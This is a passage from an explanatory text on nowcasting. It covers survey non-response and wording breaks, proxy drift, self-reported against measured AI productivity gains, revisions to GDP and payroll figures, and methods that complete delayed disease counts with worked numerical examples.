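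Surveys' early release explains only part of their impact. Basselier and colleagues recalculated the ranking as if agencies published all hard data on the last day of the month. Euro-area industrial production rose to first place, but the PMI was still second, and the surveys' combined impact was still larger than that of the hard data. This may be partly because surveys often ask firms what they expect to happen and tend to cover more sectors.

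Consumer confidence, which the press follows closely, had almost no impact on the nowcast. But these impacts measure how much each series moves one model's nowcast, which is not quite the same as how much it improves accuracy. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked series, the nowcasts got worse. A series with little direct effect on GDP can still help the model predict the series that matter more.

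French results also suggest that surveys are most useful early on. *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets*, a summary of research at the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that models using many series, including detailed survey answers, improve most on conventional methods before the quarter's first hard data arrive.

### When fewer people respond

A low response rate makes a survey less precise, but it causes bias only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 5% of the labour force is unemployed. If 80% of employed people and 75% of unemployed people respond, the survey will show unemployment of 4.7%. If those response rates fall to 20% and 15%, the survey will show 3.8%, even though the gap between the groups is still five points. If unemployed people were more likely to respond than employed people, the survey would overstate unemployment.

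This became a practical problem in the United Kingdom, where the response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell from around 40% before the pandemic to below 20% in 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's unemployment estimates. As a stopgap, it projected earlier survey results forward using payroll-tax and benefit records, which don't depend on people agreeing to an interview.

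Statisticians can weight survey answers so that the sample matches the population by age, sex and region. This helps only if people who respond resemble non-respondents of the same age, sex and region.

The Dutch labour force survey provides a partial check because it interviews each household five times, at three-month intervals, and so produces five separate estimates of unemployment every month. In *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*, Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2020) report that the estimate from first interviews is systematically higher than the others. They attribute the gap to households dropping out, differences in method and wording in later interviews, and people changing their behaviour or their answers after being interviewed once.

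Statistics Netherlands corrects for the gap with a state-space model in which all five estimates measure the same unemployment, but the last four each have their own bias. The model assumes that the first interview is unbiased. The survey data cannot be used to check this, since comparing the five estimates shows only the differences between them. If unemployed people were already avoiding the first interview, all five estimates could be too low.

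### When the question changes

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau broadened the question about AI in its regular survey of businesses. It had previously asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%.

Joining the two sets of figures would make adoption appear to have grown by 80% almost immediately. Most of the jump must come from the wording, because a firm that used AI only for marketing or bookkeeping could now answer yes. A broader question produces a higher figure than a narrower one, so at least the direction of the error is known.

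The safest remedy is to treat the changed question as a new series and calculate growth only within each series. A nowcaster who needs one continuous series can add a shift to the measurement equation:

reported share = share under the old question + shift × D + error

where D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The difficulty is separating the shift from real growth. If adoption had been rising by half a point a month, for example, the shift would be about 7.5 points rather than 8. Asking half the sample each version for a few months would measure it directly. Even then, the shift may not stay constant, because firms could adopt AI faster in some business functions than in others. Statistics Netherlands' model also allows for breaks caused by several redesigns of the Dutch survey.

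### When the link to the target drifts

Google Flu Trends used the volume of flu-related searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. It was appealing because the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) analysed why Google Flu Trends failed and concluded that its large errors were mostly avoidable.

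*The Parable of Google Flu* reports that by February 2013 Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's, even though Google had designed its system to predict CDC reports. BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* quotes the paper's finding that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

Healthy people may search for flu after seeing alarming news reports, and changes to a search engine can alter what people type or click. If the number of searches per patient doubles, a model with fixed coefficients will estimate twice as much flu.

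An error that nearly always has the same sign is fairly easy to correct. Suppose the newest CDC figure, two weeks old, is 3%, and the search model's estimate for that week was 6%. If the model's estimate for this week is 8%, a simple correction halves it to 4%. Lazer and colleagues recommended a more careful version, combining the search estimates with the delayed CDC data and regularly recalibrating the link between them. The combination was substantially more accurate than either source alone.

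Some later models use searches to supplement official data rather than replace them. Schiavoni and colleagues, citing Google Flu Trends as a warning, added Dutch searches about jobs and economic uncertainty to the labour force model. Search data are available immediately, whereas the survey results take a month. The model condenses the search terms into a few factors, which limits the influence of irrelevant terms, and each new survey result corrects the unemployment estimate. The searches significantly improved the model's fit, but the size of the improvement depended on choices such as using weekly or monthly search data.

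Recalibrating a proxy works only if a trustworthy figure eventually arrives. The flu figures arrived after two weeks, but for some questions about AI, researchers have to make the reliable measurements themselves.

### Self-reported gains from AI

Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is quick, but they may not know, because they have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI.

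METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared such estimates with measured times in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

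METR (2025) found that AI slowed developers down and that developers misjudged its effect on their speed. It considered the second finding much more robust. The slowdown was measured in a small group using the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. Among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. Among the new recruits, it shortened tasks by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

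Non-response affected the experiment too. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and lower pay probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore thinks the results probably understate the speed-up. Self-reports overstated it in the first trial, so the true effect may lie between the experimental and self-reported estimates, but neither shows where.

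The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not.

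The survey probably has selection bias too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People who used AI more also reported larger gains, so the medians are too high if heavy users were more likely to respond. METR checked seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

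Subtracting 40 points from every self-report would be unsound, because METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both estimates and measurements from the same people on the same metric. The size of the error may also have changed with the tools and may differ between groups. METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than individual workers, and repeating the survey with the same participants.

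The gap between self-reports and other evidence was larger still in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of the company that develops Claude. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the models' scores on the company's index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

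The employee polls and the test index measure different things. Employees could become far more productive without the models improving at the same rate, for example if experiments had to wait for computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence for this reason, and because staff had put little effort into their answers. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the conclusions are hard for outsiders to verify.

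METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI best. The pilot compared only two models on one task, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

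## Allowing for figures that will be revised

Recalibrating a proxy means comparing it with a more trustworthy figure, which in economics usually comes from a statistical agency. Agencies revise these figures, so a nowcaster has to choose which version to estimate and decide how far to trust the versions already published.

### First release or later figure

The table shows BEA's successive estimates of American growth for four recent quarters, at annual rates.

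| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| January to March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July to September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | due 23 December |

In February, BEA (2026) put GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4%. BEA halved the figure in March, and in April *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* lowered it to 0.5%, mainly because investment had been weaker than first thought. A nowcast of 0.8% would have looked 0.6 points too low in February and 0.3 points too high in April. The next quarter's figure was revised up by half a point in the third estimate, and *GDP (Third Estimate)* gives lower imports as the main reason.

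Investors usually want to predict the first release, because markets react to it on the day. People who maintain a nowcasting model may also prefer to predict it, because they can score the model against it within about a month. A central bank has more use for a later, fuller figure, because its decisions depend on the actual state of the economy. Historians of economic policy need the early figures. Runkle (1998), in *Revisionist History*, points out that researchers must consider what the data showed at the time to understand policymakers' decisions, and that most had ignored this.

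Anyone who chooses a later figure as the target has to state which one. BEA's third estimate comes about 90 days after the quarter ends. Each September BEA updates its estimates for several past years, and about every five years it overhauls the accounts, sometimes changing what GDP includes. A nowcaster cannot reasonably expect to predict a change of definition, so a target such as "the figure after the first September update" is fairer than "the final figure".

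Nobody can observe GDP directly, so BEA cannot measure how accurate any version is. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) explain in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* that BEA instead measures reliability, which is how much successive estimates differ. A figure can be reliable in this sense and still be wrong. The American unemployment rate comes directly from a survey and is one of the few major series without regular revisions, but it is still subject to the non-response problems described earlier.

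### News revisions and noise revisions

Let x be the first release, y the later figure and r = y − x the revision. Economists distinguish two extreme cases.

In the first case, x is a flawed measurement of y:

x = y + e

In a noise revision, the first release equals the later figure y plus an error e that averages zero and is unrelated to y. The error might come from a small sample or a clerical mistake, and the revision r removes it, so r = −e. High first releases are more likely than low ones to contain a positive error, so they tend to fall when revised, while low ones tend to rise. The first release also varies more than the later figure, because it contains the error as well as the true movement.

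In the second case, x is the best possible forecast of y from the information available at the time:

y = x + v

Here v is the effect of information that arrived after the agency published x. It averages zero and is unrelated to x or to anything else known at publication. This is a news revision, which nobody could have predicted. The later figure varies more than the first release because the first release, like any good forecast, leaves out information that is not yet available.

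Two regressions on past data can tell the cases apart:

revision = a + b × first release + error

revision = a + b × later figure + error

Both a and b should be zero in the first regression if revisions are pure news, and in the second if they are pure noise. A stricter version of the first test adds other information that was available at the time, such as interest rates. If any of it predicts the revision, the agency did not use all the information it could have.

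### What the tests have found

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied these ideas to American gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure of output. They compared five successive estimates for each of the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. BEA made the earliest about 15 days before the quarter ended, and the last was the figure as it stood in February 1985. They used series that BEA had adjusted to consistent definitions, so that changes in definition would not affect the results.

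The results favoured news. The standard deviation of inflation-adjusted growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the last, as expected if early figures are forecasts. For unadjusted growth, the revision from the 75-day estimate to the final one had a correlation of 0.55 with the final figure and 0.24 with the 75-day estimate, the latter too small to distinguish from zero in 28 quarters. Neither interest rates nor stock prices predicted the revisions.

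Unlike the other revisions, those between the 45-day and 75-day estimates were predictable. They were upward on average, but small. Mankiw and Shapiro warn that the tests have limited power because they cover so few quarters, and the evidence was weaker for growth adjusted for inflation than for unadjusted growth.

Two years earlier, in *Are Preliminary Announcements of the Money Stock Rational Forecasts?*, Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro (1984) had found the opposite for the American money stock, whose revisions looked like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the agencies' working methods explain the difference. BEA's staff met to review and adjust their estimates before publication. The Federal Reserve both measured the money stock and tried to control it, so it may have been reluctant to apply judgement to the numbers. If this is right, whether revisions are noise or news depends on the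 compiler as much as on the economy. They will be noise if the agency simply adds up the reports it has received, and news if it fills the gaps with good forecasts.

Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major American economic series did not average zero, were large compared with the series themselves, and could be predicted from information available at the time of the first announcement. Because they were predictable, the revisions were not pure news. They were not pure noise either, since measurement errors that cancel out over time would leave an average revision of zero.

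A constant bias would be the easiest defect to correct, but the size of any bias in GDP is hard to establish. *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (Lubik and Titcomb, 2026) reports that the final figure for American growth has exceeded the first release by an average of 0.35 points since 1983, a statistically significant difference. For 1999 to 2022, Fixler and colleagues find an average revision of 0.00 from the first release to the latest figure. The bias may have been concentrated before 1999, or the results may differ because the studies treat different figures as final. Either way, adding 0.35 points to each first release would have made the estimates for those 24 years worse on average.

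### How the type of revision changes the estimate

Suppose growth averages 2% with a variance of 4, and the first release for the latest quarter is 3%. Past revisions have had a variance of 1.

If those revisions were pure noise, the Kalman weight from the earlier worked example applies. The weight on the first release is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the best estimate is

2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 2.8%

The first regression gives the same answer. Under these assumptions b is −0.2, so a first release one point above average should be revised down by 0.2 points. If the revisions were pure news, b would be zero and the best estimate would stay at 3%.

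A mixture of news and noise gives a result in between. The middle row of the table shows the case where each accounts for half the variance of revisions.

| Type of revision | Weight on first release | Best estimate | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.80 | 2.80% | 0.80 | 1.0% to 4.6% |
| Half and half | 0.88 | 2.88% | 0.94 | 1.0% to 4.8% |
| Pure news | 1.00 | 3.00% | 1.00 | 1.0% to 5.0% |

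The best estimate changes by 0.2 points between the extremes, which is small compared with an interval about four points wide. The correction would be larger for a more extreme first release. If BEA had announced 8%, the best estimate assuming pure noise would be 6.8%.

The distinction matters less before the first release comes out. As long as revisions average zero and the nowcaster has no information that the agency lacks, the best nowcast of the first release is also the best nowcast of the later figure, and only the margins of error differ. With news revisions, the later figure is harder to predict than the first release because it also reflects information that nobody has yet. With noise revisions, the first release is harder to predict because it contains an error that will later be removed. Readers therefore need to know which figure a reported margin of error applies to.

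The type of revision also determines whether an old release is worth keeping. Suppose the agency revises its 3% to 2.6%, and the 2.6% is more precise. If revisions are news, the new figure replaces the old one, and the best estimate is 2.6%. If both figures are noisy measurements with unrelated errors, and the second has an error variance of 0.25, the best estimate combines both figures with the long-run average, giving 2.65%.

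### Estimating on figures of the same age

In most data sets, the older figures have been revised many times and the newest not at all. On 25 November 2026, for example, BEA's figure for the last quarter of 2025 had been through two monthly revisions and the September update, while its figure for the third quarter of 2026 had been revised only once. A regression fitted to such data mostly estimates how revised indicators relate to GDP, but the nowcaster then applies it to unrevised indicators.

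Suppose GDP growth changes by 0.5 points for each one-point change in the true growth of industrial production. Production growth has a variance of 4, and the noise in its first release has a variance of 1, as before. On average, only 0.8 points of a one-point rise in the first release will remain after revision, so the right coefficient for a first release is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A regression on revised figures would give 0.5, and the nowcast would change too much with every new production figure. If the revisions were pure news, the coefficient would be 0.5 for both first releases and revised figures, and only the margin of error would differ.

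Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003), in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting*, recommend estimating the equation on figures of the same age as those it will later be used with. In the table of BEA estimates, this means reading down one column instead of taking the newest number in each row. A model that uses the latest month and the two before it needs three columns, for figures that are unrevised, revised once and revised twice. When they predicted American GDP growth from industrial production, employment and retail sales, this method gave clearly better forecasts than the conventional approach.

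The method needs no theory about news or noise, because the coefficients adapt to whatever pattern the past revisions had. It needs an archive of old vintages, and it assumes that the agency's first releases are as reliable now as they were in the past. That assumption can fail. In 2015 BEA began receiving some Census Bureau data sooner, which changed the pattern of its early revisions, so first releases from before then are a poor guide to how far to trust one today.

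### Modelling each release

A more ambitious remedy treats the true figure as a latent state and every release as an imperfect measurement of it. Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling Data Revisions*, set out a state-space model that allows for both kinds of error. A simplified version with three releases looks like this:

release 1 = truth − v₁ − v₂ + e₁

release 2 = truth − v₂ + e₂

release 3 = truth + e₃

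The v terms are news, and the e terms are noise. The information in v₁ reaches the agency between the first and second releases, and v₂ arrives between the second and third. Ordinary measurement equations assume that errors are unrelated to the truth, but v₁ and v₂ are parts of the truth that the agency has not yet seen, so the model has to include them in the equation for how the truth moves. The Kalman filter can then weight each release according to its age and handle quarters that have had only one release so far.

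Comparing the releases cannot expose an error that they all share, as with the repeated interviews in the Dutch labour force survey, so every model of this kind needs an assumption about that error. Kishor and Koenig (2012), in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision*, assume that after a certain number of revisions the published figure is an efficient estimate, so any further changes are pure news. They make no assumption about whether the earlier revisions are news or noise.

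*A State Space Approach to Extracting the Signal from Uncertain Data*, by Cunningham and colleagues at the Bank of England (2012), describes a two-step method for estimating the true series behind official figures. The first step uses the history of revisions to estimate how errors in the figures behave, including how they shrink as the figures get older. The second step builds those results into the model that estimates the series. The model can also use business surveys as extra measurements, which helps most for recent quarters, where the official figures are least certain.

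An ordinary dynamic factor model gives some protection against revisions. It assigns most of the noise in a single series to that series' own component, so the noise has limited influence on the common factor. Revisions that affect many series distort the common factor more, because the model treats them as a change in the economy. The protection against noise in single series partly explains why the economists discussed earlier could ignore revisions when deriving their update formula and still produce useful nowcasts.

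Acting on corrected figures can create a further problem for central banks. Lubik and Titcomb describe theoretical work in which a central bank weighs each new inflation figure against what it already believed. This is statistically sensible, but it weakens the bank's response to the data. In the model, the response can become so weak that a mistaken belief about inflation fulfils itself. The bank would avoid this problem by responding directly to the published figures. However, this argument is about how strongly a bank should react to its estimate, and is no reason to think the uncorrected figure is a better estimate of the economy.

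### How large GDP revisions are

Revisions within the first three months are moderate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) puts the average change between the first and third estimates at 0.52 percentage points, up or down, for 2000 to 2024. The average has more than halved since 2010–2014.

The eventual revisions are much larger. Fixler and colleagues compared each early estimate with the latest figure, using data from 1999 to 2022. The sizes given here ignore whether a revision was up or down.

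| Early estimate of real GDP growth | Average size of revision to latest figure | Average revision | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (about 30 days) | 1.21 points | 0.00 | 1.56 |
| Second (about 60 days) | 1.18 points | −0.08 | 1.50 |
| Third (about 90 days) | 1.19 points | −0.17 | 1.50 |

The third estimate, published two months after the first, is barely closer to the eventual value. Most of the revision comes in the annual and five-yearly updates, when BEA adds data from tax records and full business censuses and changes its methods. A nowcaster trying to predict the figure after years of revision will therefore gain little accuracy from treating the third estimate as final.

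Fixler and colleagues also show how to turn these results into a margin of error. From the first to the second estimate, the average revision was 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If revisions are normally distributed, 90% of them should lie between −0.87 and +1.07 points. The upward revision of 0.9 points in November 2026 surprised economists, but it falls inside that range. They had expected 0.1 points, which is also the historical average.

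The same calculation for the latest figure gives a range of about 2.6 points in each direction. A first estimate of 3% is thus compatible with an eventual figure from 0.4% to 5.6%. The range is wider than it would be in calmer years because the study includes the COVID quarters. BEA nevertheless considers its first estimates reliable, on the grounds that revisions rarely change the overall picture. Before adjusting for inflation, the first estimate and the latest figure agreed 97% of the time on whether the economy grew or shrank. But growth is seldom negative before that adjustment, so a high rate of agreement is easy to achieve.

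Estimates of the parts of GDP are revised more than estimates of the total. The average revision from the first estimate to the latest was 1.08 points for consumer spending, 4.69 for private investment and 8.31 for business structures such as factories and offices. Some of these errors cancel when BEA adds the parts together. Mankiw and Shapiro quote the statistician George Jaszi, who called this cancellation the "guardian angel of national income estimators". The cancellation also complicates nowcasts built up from components, because a model can match the first estimate of every component and still show growth coming from a surge in investment that later revisions remove.

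### Why American job figures changed so much

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs with a monthly survey of more than 600,000 workplaces, which employ about a quarter of American payroll workers. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains how BLS turns the answers into a national total. BLS calculates the rate of job growth among workplaces that answered in both the current and the previous month. It applies that rate to the previous month's total, then adds a model's estimate of the net effect of businesses opening and closing. The survey cannot capture this effect, because closed businesses don't answer and new ones can't enter the sample for at least a year after hiring their first employee.

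The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes two monthly revisions to each month's figure, because late answers arrive and because it re-estimates the seasonal factors that remove regular patterns such as Christmas hiring. In an example from its slides, the two revisions in one month's report added 56,000 jobs in total, half from late answers and half from new seasonal factors.

Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) replaces its March jobs total with a count based mainly on unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers have to file. Since each monthly total builds on the one before, errors in the same direction accumulate until this correction. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the March 2025 total was 911,000 jobs too high. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction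 at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5% of the total, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years.

The correction lowered average job growth over the twelve months to March 2025 by about 72,000 a month. The error was only 0.5% of the level of employment, but it was large relative to the monthly change, which is what economists mostly watch.

BLS named two likely causes but warned that its research was preliminary. First, businesses had reported fewer workers in their tax filings than in the survey. Second, businesses that did not answer the survey had reported fewer workers in their tax filings than those that did, which is a form of non-response bias.

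The model of business openings and closings is another obvious possible source of error, since its forecasts supplied more than 70% of the private-sector job gains that BLS first published for the twelve months to March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* notes that the model usually makes early estimates more accurate but can make them less so when conditions change quickly. BLS had already adjusted the model for April to October 2024 to take account of current survey results. According to Decker, this reduced the 2025 correction by about 200,000 jobs. BLS made the adjustment permanent with the data for January 2026, although random errors in the survey can now affect the model's estimate as well.

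Between September 2025 and February 2026, this revision was about as predictable as a revision can be. BLS had announced that its March 2025 total was probably 911,000 jobs too high but, as usual, left the official series unchanged until the final correction was ready. A nowcaster could have subtracted that 911,000 from the published total and come within 49,000 jobs of the corrected level.

It is riskier to predict the correction before the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces it. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) reports a preliminary correction of only 79,000 jobs for March 2026, although two large downward corrections, including a cut of 598,000 to the March 2024 total, might have made a third seem likely. The final figure is due in February 2027 and may differ. The preliminary total combines larger changes that mostly cancel, including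 a cut of about 155,000 jobs in retail and an increase of 135,000 in transport and warehousing. BLS projected past corrections into its current estimates until the early 2000s, when it replaced that procedure with the openings-and-closings model.

Lubik and Titcomb find that payroll revisions in the same direction tend to come in clusters, and conclude that they are partly predictable. That conclusion needs qualifying because BLS spreads each annual correction evenly over the preceding months, so they are all revised in the same direction. A nowcaster can't use this pattern to predict those revisions, because the correction is known only after the affected months have passed. Mankiw and Shapiro pointed out in 1986, in their work on GNP, that successive revisions can be correlated even when nobody could have predicted any of them in time.

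Revisions can also reduce public trust in an agency. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner in August 2025 after a monthly report lowered earlier job gains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says*. But revisions make the estimates more precise. Survey answers that arrive in time for the second estimate reduce the standard error of the monthly job change from about 82,000 to 73,000, according to the BLS slides.

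### Why trends are least reliable at the end of the data

Some estimates of the present are revised heavily even when the underlying data hardly change. Seasonal adjustment is a mild case. In the BLS example, the second revision to September's job growth was 32,000, and late answers accounted for only 3,000 of that. The rest came from re-estimating the normal seasonal pattern with one more month of data.

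The output gap is a more serious case. It is the difference between actual output and the economy's underlying trend, and central banks use it to judge whether the economy is overheating. The trend is fairly easy to estimate for a past quarter, because there are data from before and after it, but harder for the latest quarter because there are no later data yet.

Suppose the trend in any quarter is the average of output in that quarter, the two before it and the two after it. Output was 102 and 103 in the third and fourth quarters of the series. The first release for the fifth quarter is 103.5, which the agency later revises to 104. Output stays at 104 for the next two quarters. When the first release comes out, however, the economist expects output to keep growing by 1 a quarter, as it had before, and uses those forecasts in the average.

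| Estimate of the fifth-quarter gap | Output figures used | Trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at the time | 102, 103, 103.5, then forecasts of 104.5 and 105.5 | 103.7 | −0.2 |
| Same cut-off date, revised data | 102, 103, 104, then forecasts of 105 and 106 | 104.0 | 0.0 |
| Made two quarters later | 102, 103, 104, 104, 104 | 103.4 | +0.6 |

The economy first seemed to be slightly below its trend and later turned out to have been above it. Revisions to the data explain 0.2 of the total change of 0.8, and the other 0.6 comes from learning that growth had stopped. The middle row separates the two effects because it uses revised data but none of the later quarters.

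*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) applied this comparison to American data, using several standard ways of estimating the trend. The gap estimates later changed by about as much as the size of the gap itself, so an estimate made at the time could easily have had the wrong sign. Revisions to the published data mattered, but most of the change came from the difficulty of estimating the trend at the end of the sample. The errors were worst around the turning points of the business cycle, when a central bank most needs a good estimate. Adding inflation data, which should in principle help to show whether the economy is overheating, did not make the estimates more reliable.

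Correcting for data revisions would have removed only the smaller part of these errors. Even perfect figures for the latest quarter can't show whether a slowdown is a temporary dip or the start of a lower trend. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that a series has recently sped up or slowed down relative to its trend, and it shrinks only as later observations arrive.

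## Completing counts that are still being reported

Nowcasters scale up incomplete counts to allow for reports that are still to come. Insurers developed the method because they have to set money aside for past accidents that nobody has claimed for yet. Epidemiologists later adopted it for disease counts.

### The reporting triangle

A nowcaster first sorts reports by the day of the event and by the reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. The table shows an invented disease count as it stood on Friday evening. Every report in this example arrives within two days.

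| Day of illness | Same-day reports | Next-day reports | Reports two days later | Total so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Tuesday | 23 | 13 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| Wednesday | 22 | 14 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| Thursday | 25 | 15 | not yet known | 40 | 50 |
| Friday | 30 | not yet known | not yet known | 30 | 60 |

Epidemiologists call this arrangement a reporting triangle, because the known figures end along a diagonal. The totals for the last three days are 45, 40 and 30, but the last two are incomplete, since only 50% of reports arrive on the same day and 80% by the next. Dividing each total by the share of reports that normally arrives by that stage gives 45 ÷ 1 = 45, 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 and 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60. The number of people falling ill therefore rose by a third in two days, even though the reported count fell by a third.

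Recent counts seem to fall even when the true number of cases is steady. With 50 cases a day, the reported totals for the last three days would be 50, 40 and 25 every evening.

The simplest way to avoid being misled by incomplete days is to leave them out. England's official norovirus reports omit the latest week for this reason, according to *An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025). This discards the most recent evidence, as does cutting economic series back to a common month.

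### The chain-ladder method

Insurers estimate the shares of 50% and 80% with the chain-ladder method, which works backwards from the longest delay:

- Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are old enough for all their reports to have arrived. They have 130 reports, of which 104 arrived within one day. The share is 104 ÷ 130, or 80%.
- Monday to Thursday are old enough for next-day reports to have arrived. Of their 144 reports with a delay of at most one day, 90 arrived on the same day. The share is 90 ÷ 144, or 62.5%.
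- Multiplying the two gives the share of all reports that arrive on the same day: 62.5% × 80% = 50%.

A more obvious method would use the delays of all 200 reports in the table. Of these reports, 120 (60%) arrived on the same day, 54 (27%) on the next and 26 (13%) two days later. With these shares, the estimates for the last three days would be 45, 46 and 50, so most of the rise would disappear.

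The obvious method fails because today's data omit recent events that have not yet been reported, a problem called right truncation. Friday's cases appear in the table only if they were reported the same day. Fast reports therefore make up too large a share of the data, and delays look shorter than they are. The bias gets worse as an epidemic grows, because a larger share of the data then comes from the last few days. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes using the observed delays without correction as common practice.

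Höhle and an der Heiden (2014), in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, set out the statistical correction. It draws on work by Kalbfleisch and Lawless, who studied reporting delays in the AIDS epidemic, and on a nowcasting procedure that Lawless published in 1994. The central quantity is the reverse-time hazard, the probability that a delay is exactly d days given that it is no longer than d:

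g(d) = P(delay = d | delay ≤ d)

To estimate it, the nowcaster divides the number of reports with a delay of exactly d by the number with a delay of d or less, using only events that happened at least d days ago. For those events, every report that could count towards either number has already arrived, so truncation cannot distort the ratio. If D is the longest delay, the share of reports that arrive within d days is

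F(d) = [1 − g(d + 1)] × [1 − g(d + 2)] × … × [1 − g(D)]

In the example, g(2) is 26 ÷ 130 = 0.2 and g(1) is 54 ÷ 144 = 0.375. The same-day share F(0) is therefore 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the chain-ladder result.

Both calculations assume that no delay is longer than D, which cannot be checked from the triangle. If 10% of the reports in the example will not arrive until next month, every estimated total is about 10% too low.

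The formula also assumes that delays have stayed the same. In *Nowcast-It*, Tariq, Yan and colleagues (2025) allow for changing delays by estimating the shares from a moving window of only the most recent weeks. They demonstrate the method on the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, during which escalating conflict changed how quickly reports arrived.

### A Bayesian model of events and delays

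Dividing the count so far by the share of reports expected to have arrived works poorly when that share is small. If 60 people fall ill and, on average, half the reports arrive on the same day, chance alone gives the estimate a typical error of about 8 cases. If only 4% arrive on the same day, the typical error is about 38. If no reports have arrived yet, the estimate is zero whatever the share.

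Bayesian models reduce these problems by describing every cell of the triangle together. They start with an expected number of events for each day, λₜ, and a probability p_d that a report arrives with a delay of d days. Multiplying the two gives the expected count in each cell:

expected reports for day t with delay d = λₜ × p_d

If λ is 60 on Friday and the delay probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected counts are 30, 18 and 12.

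The next step is to smooth the expected events over time. The usual choice is a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + random change

This plays the same role as the transition equation in a factor model. Friday's estimate now depends on Thursday's as well as on Friday's reports. In the example it would lie between 50 and 60, closer to 60 if cases usually change a lot from day to day. The logarithm makes the changes proportional, which suits epidemics because they tend to grow or shrink by a percentage.

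The final part of the model describes how much actual counts vary around the expected ones. Under a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so a cell with an expected count of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. Real disease counts usually vary more, for instance because a laboratory sends its results in batches. Statisticians call this overdispersion and often model it with a negative binomial distribution:

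variance = mean + mean² ÷ φ

With a mean of 100 and φ = 10, the variance is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 33. A Poisson distribution therefore produces intervals that are much too narrow for overdispersed counts.

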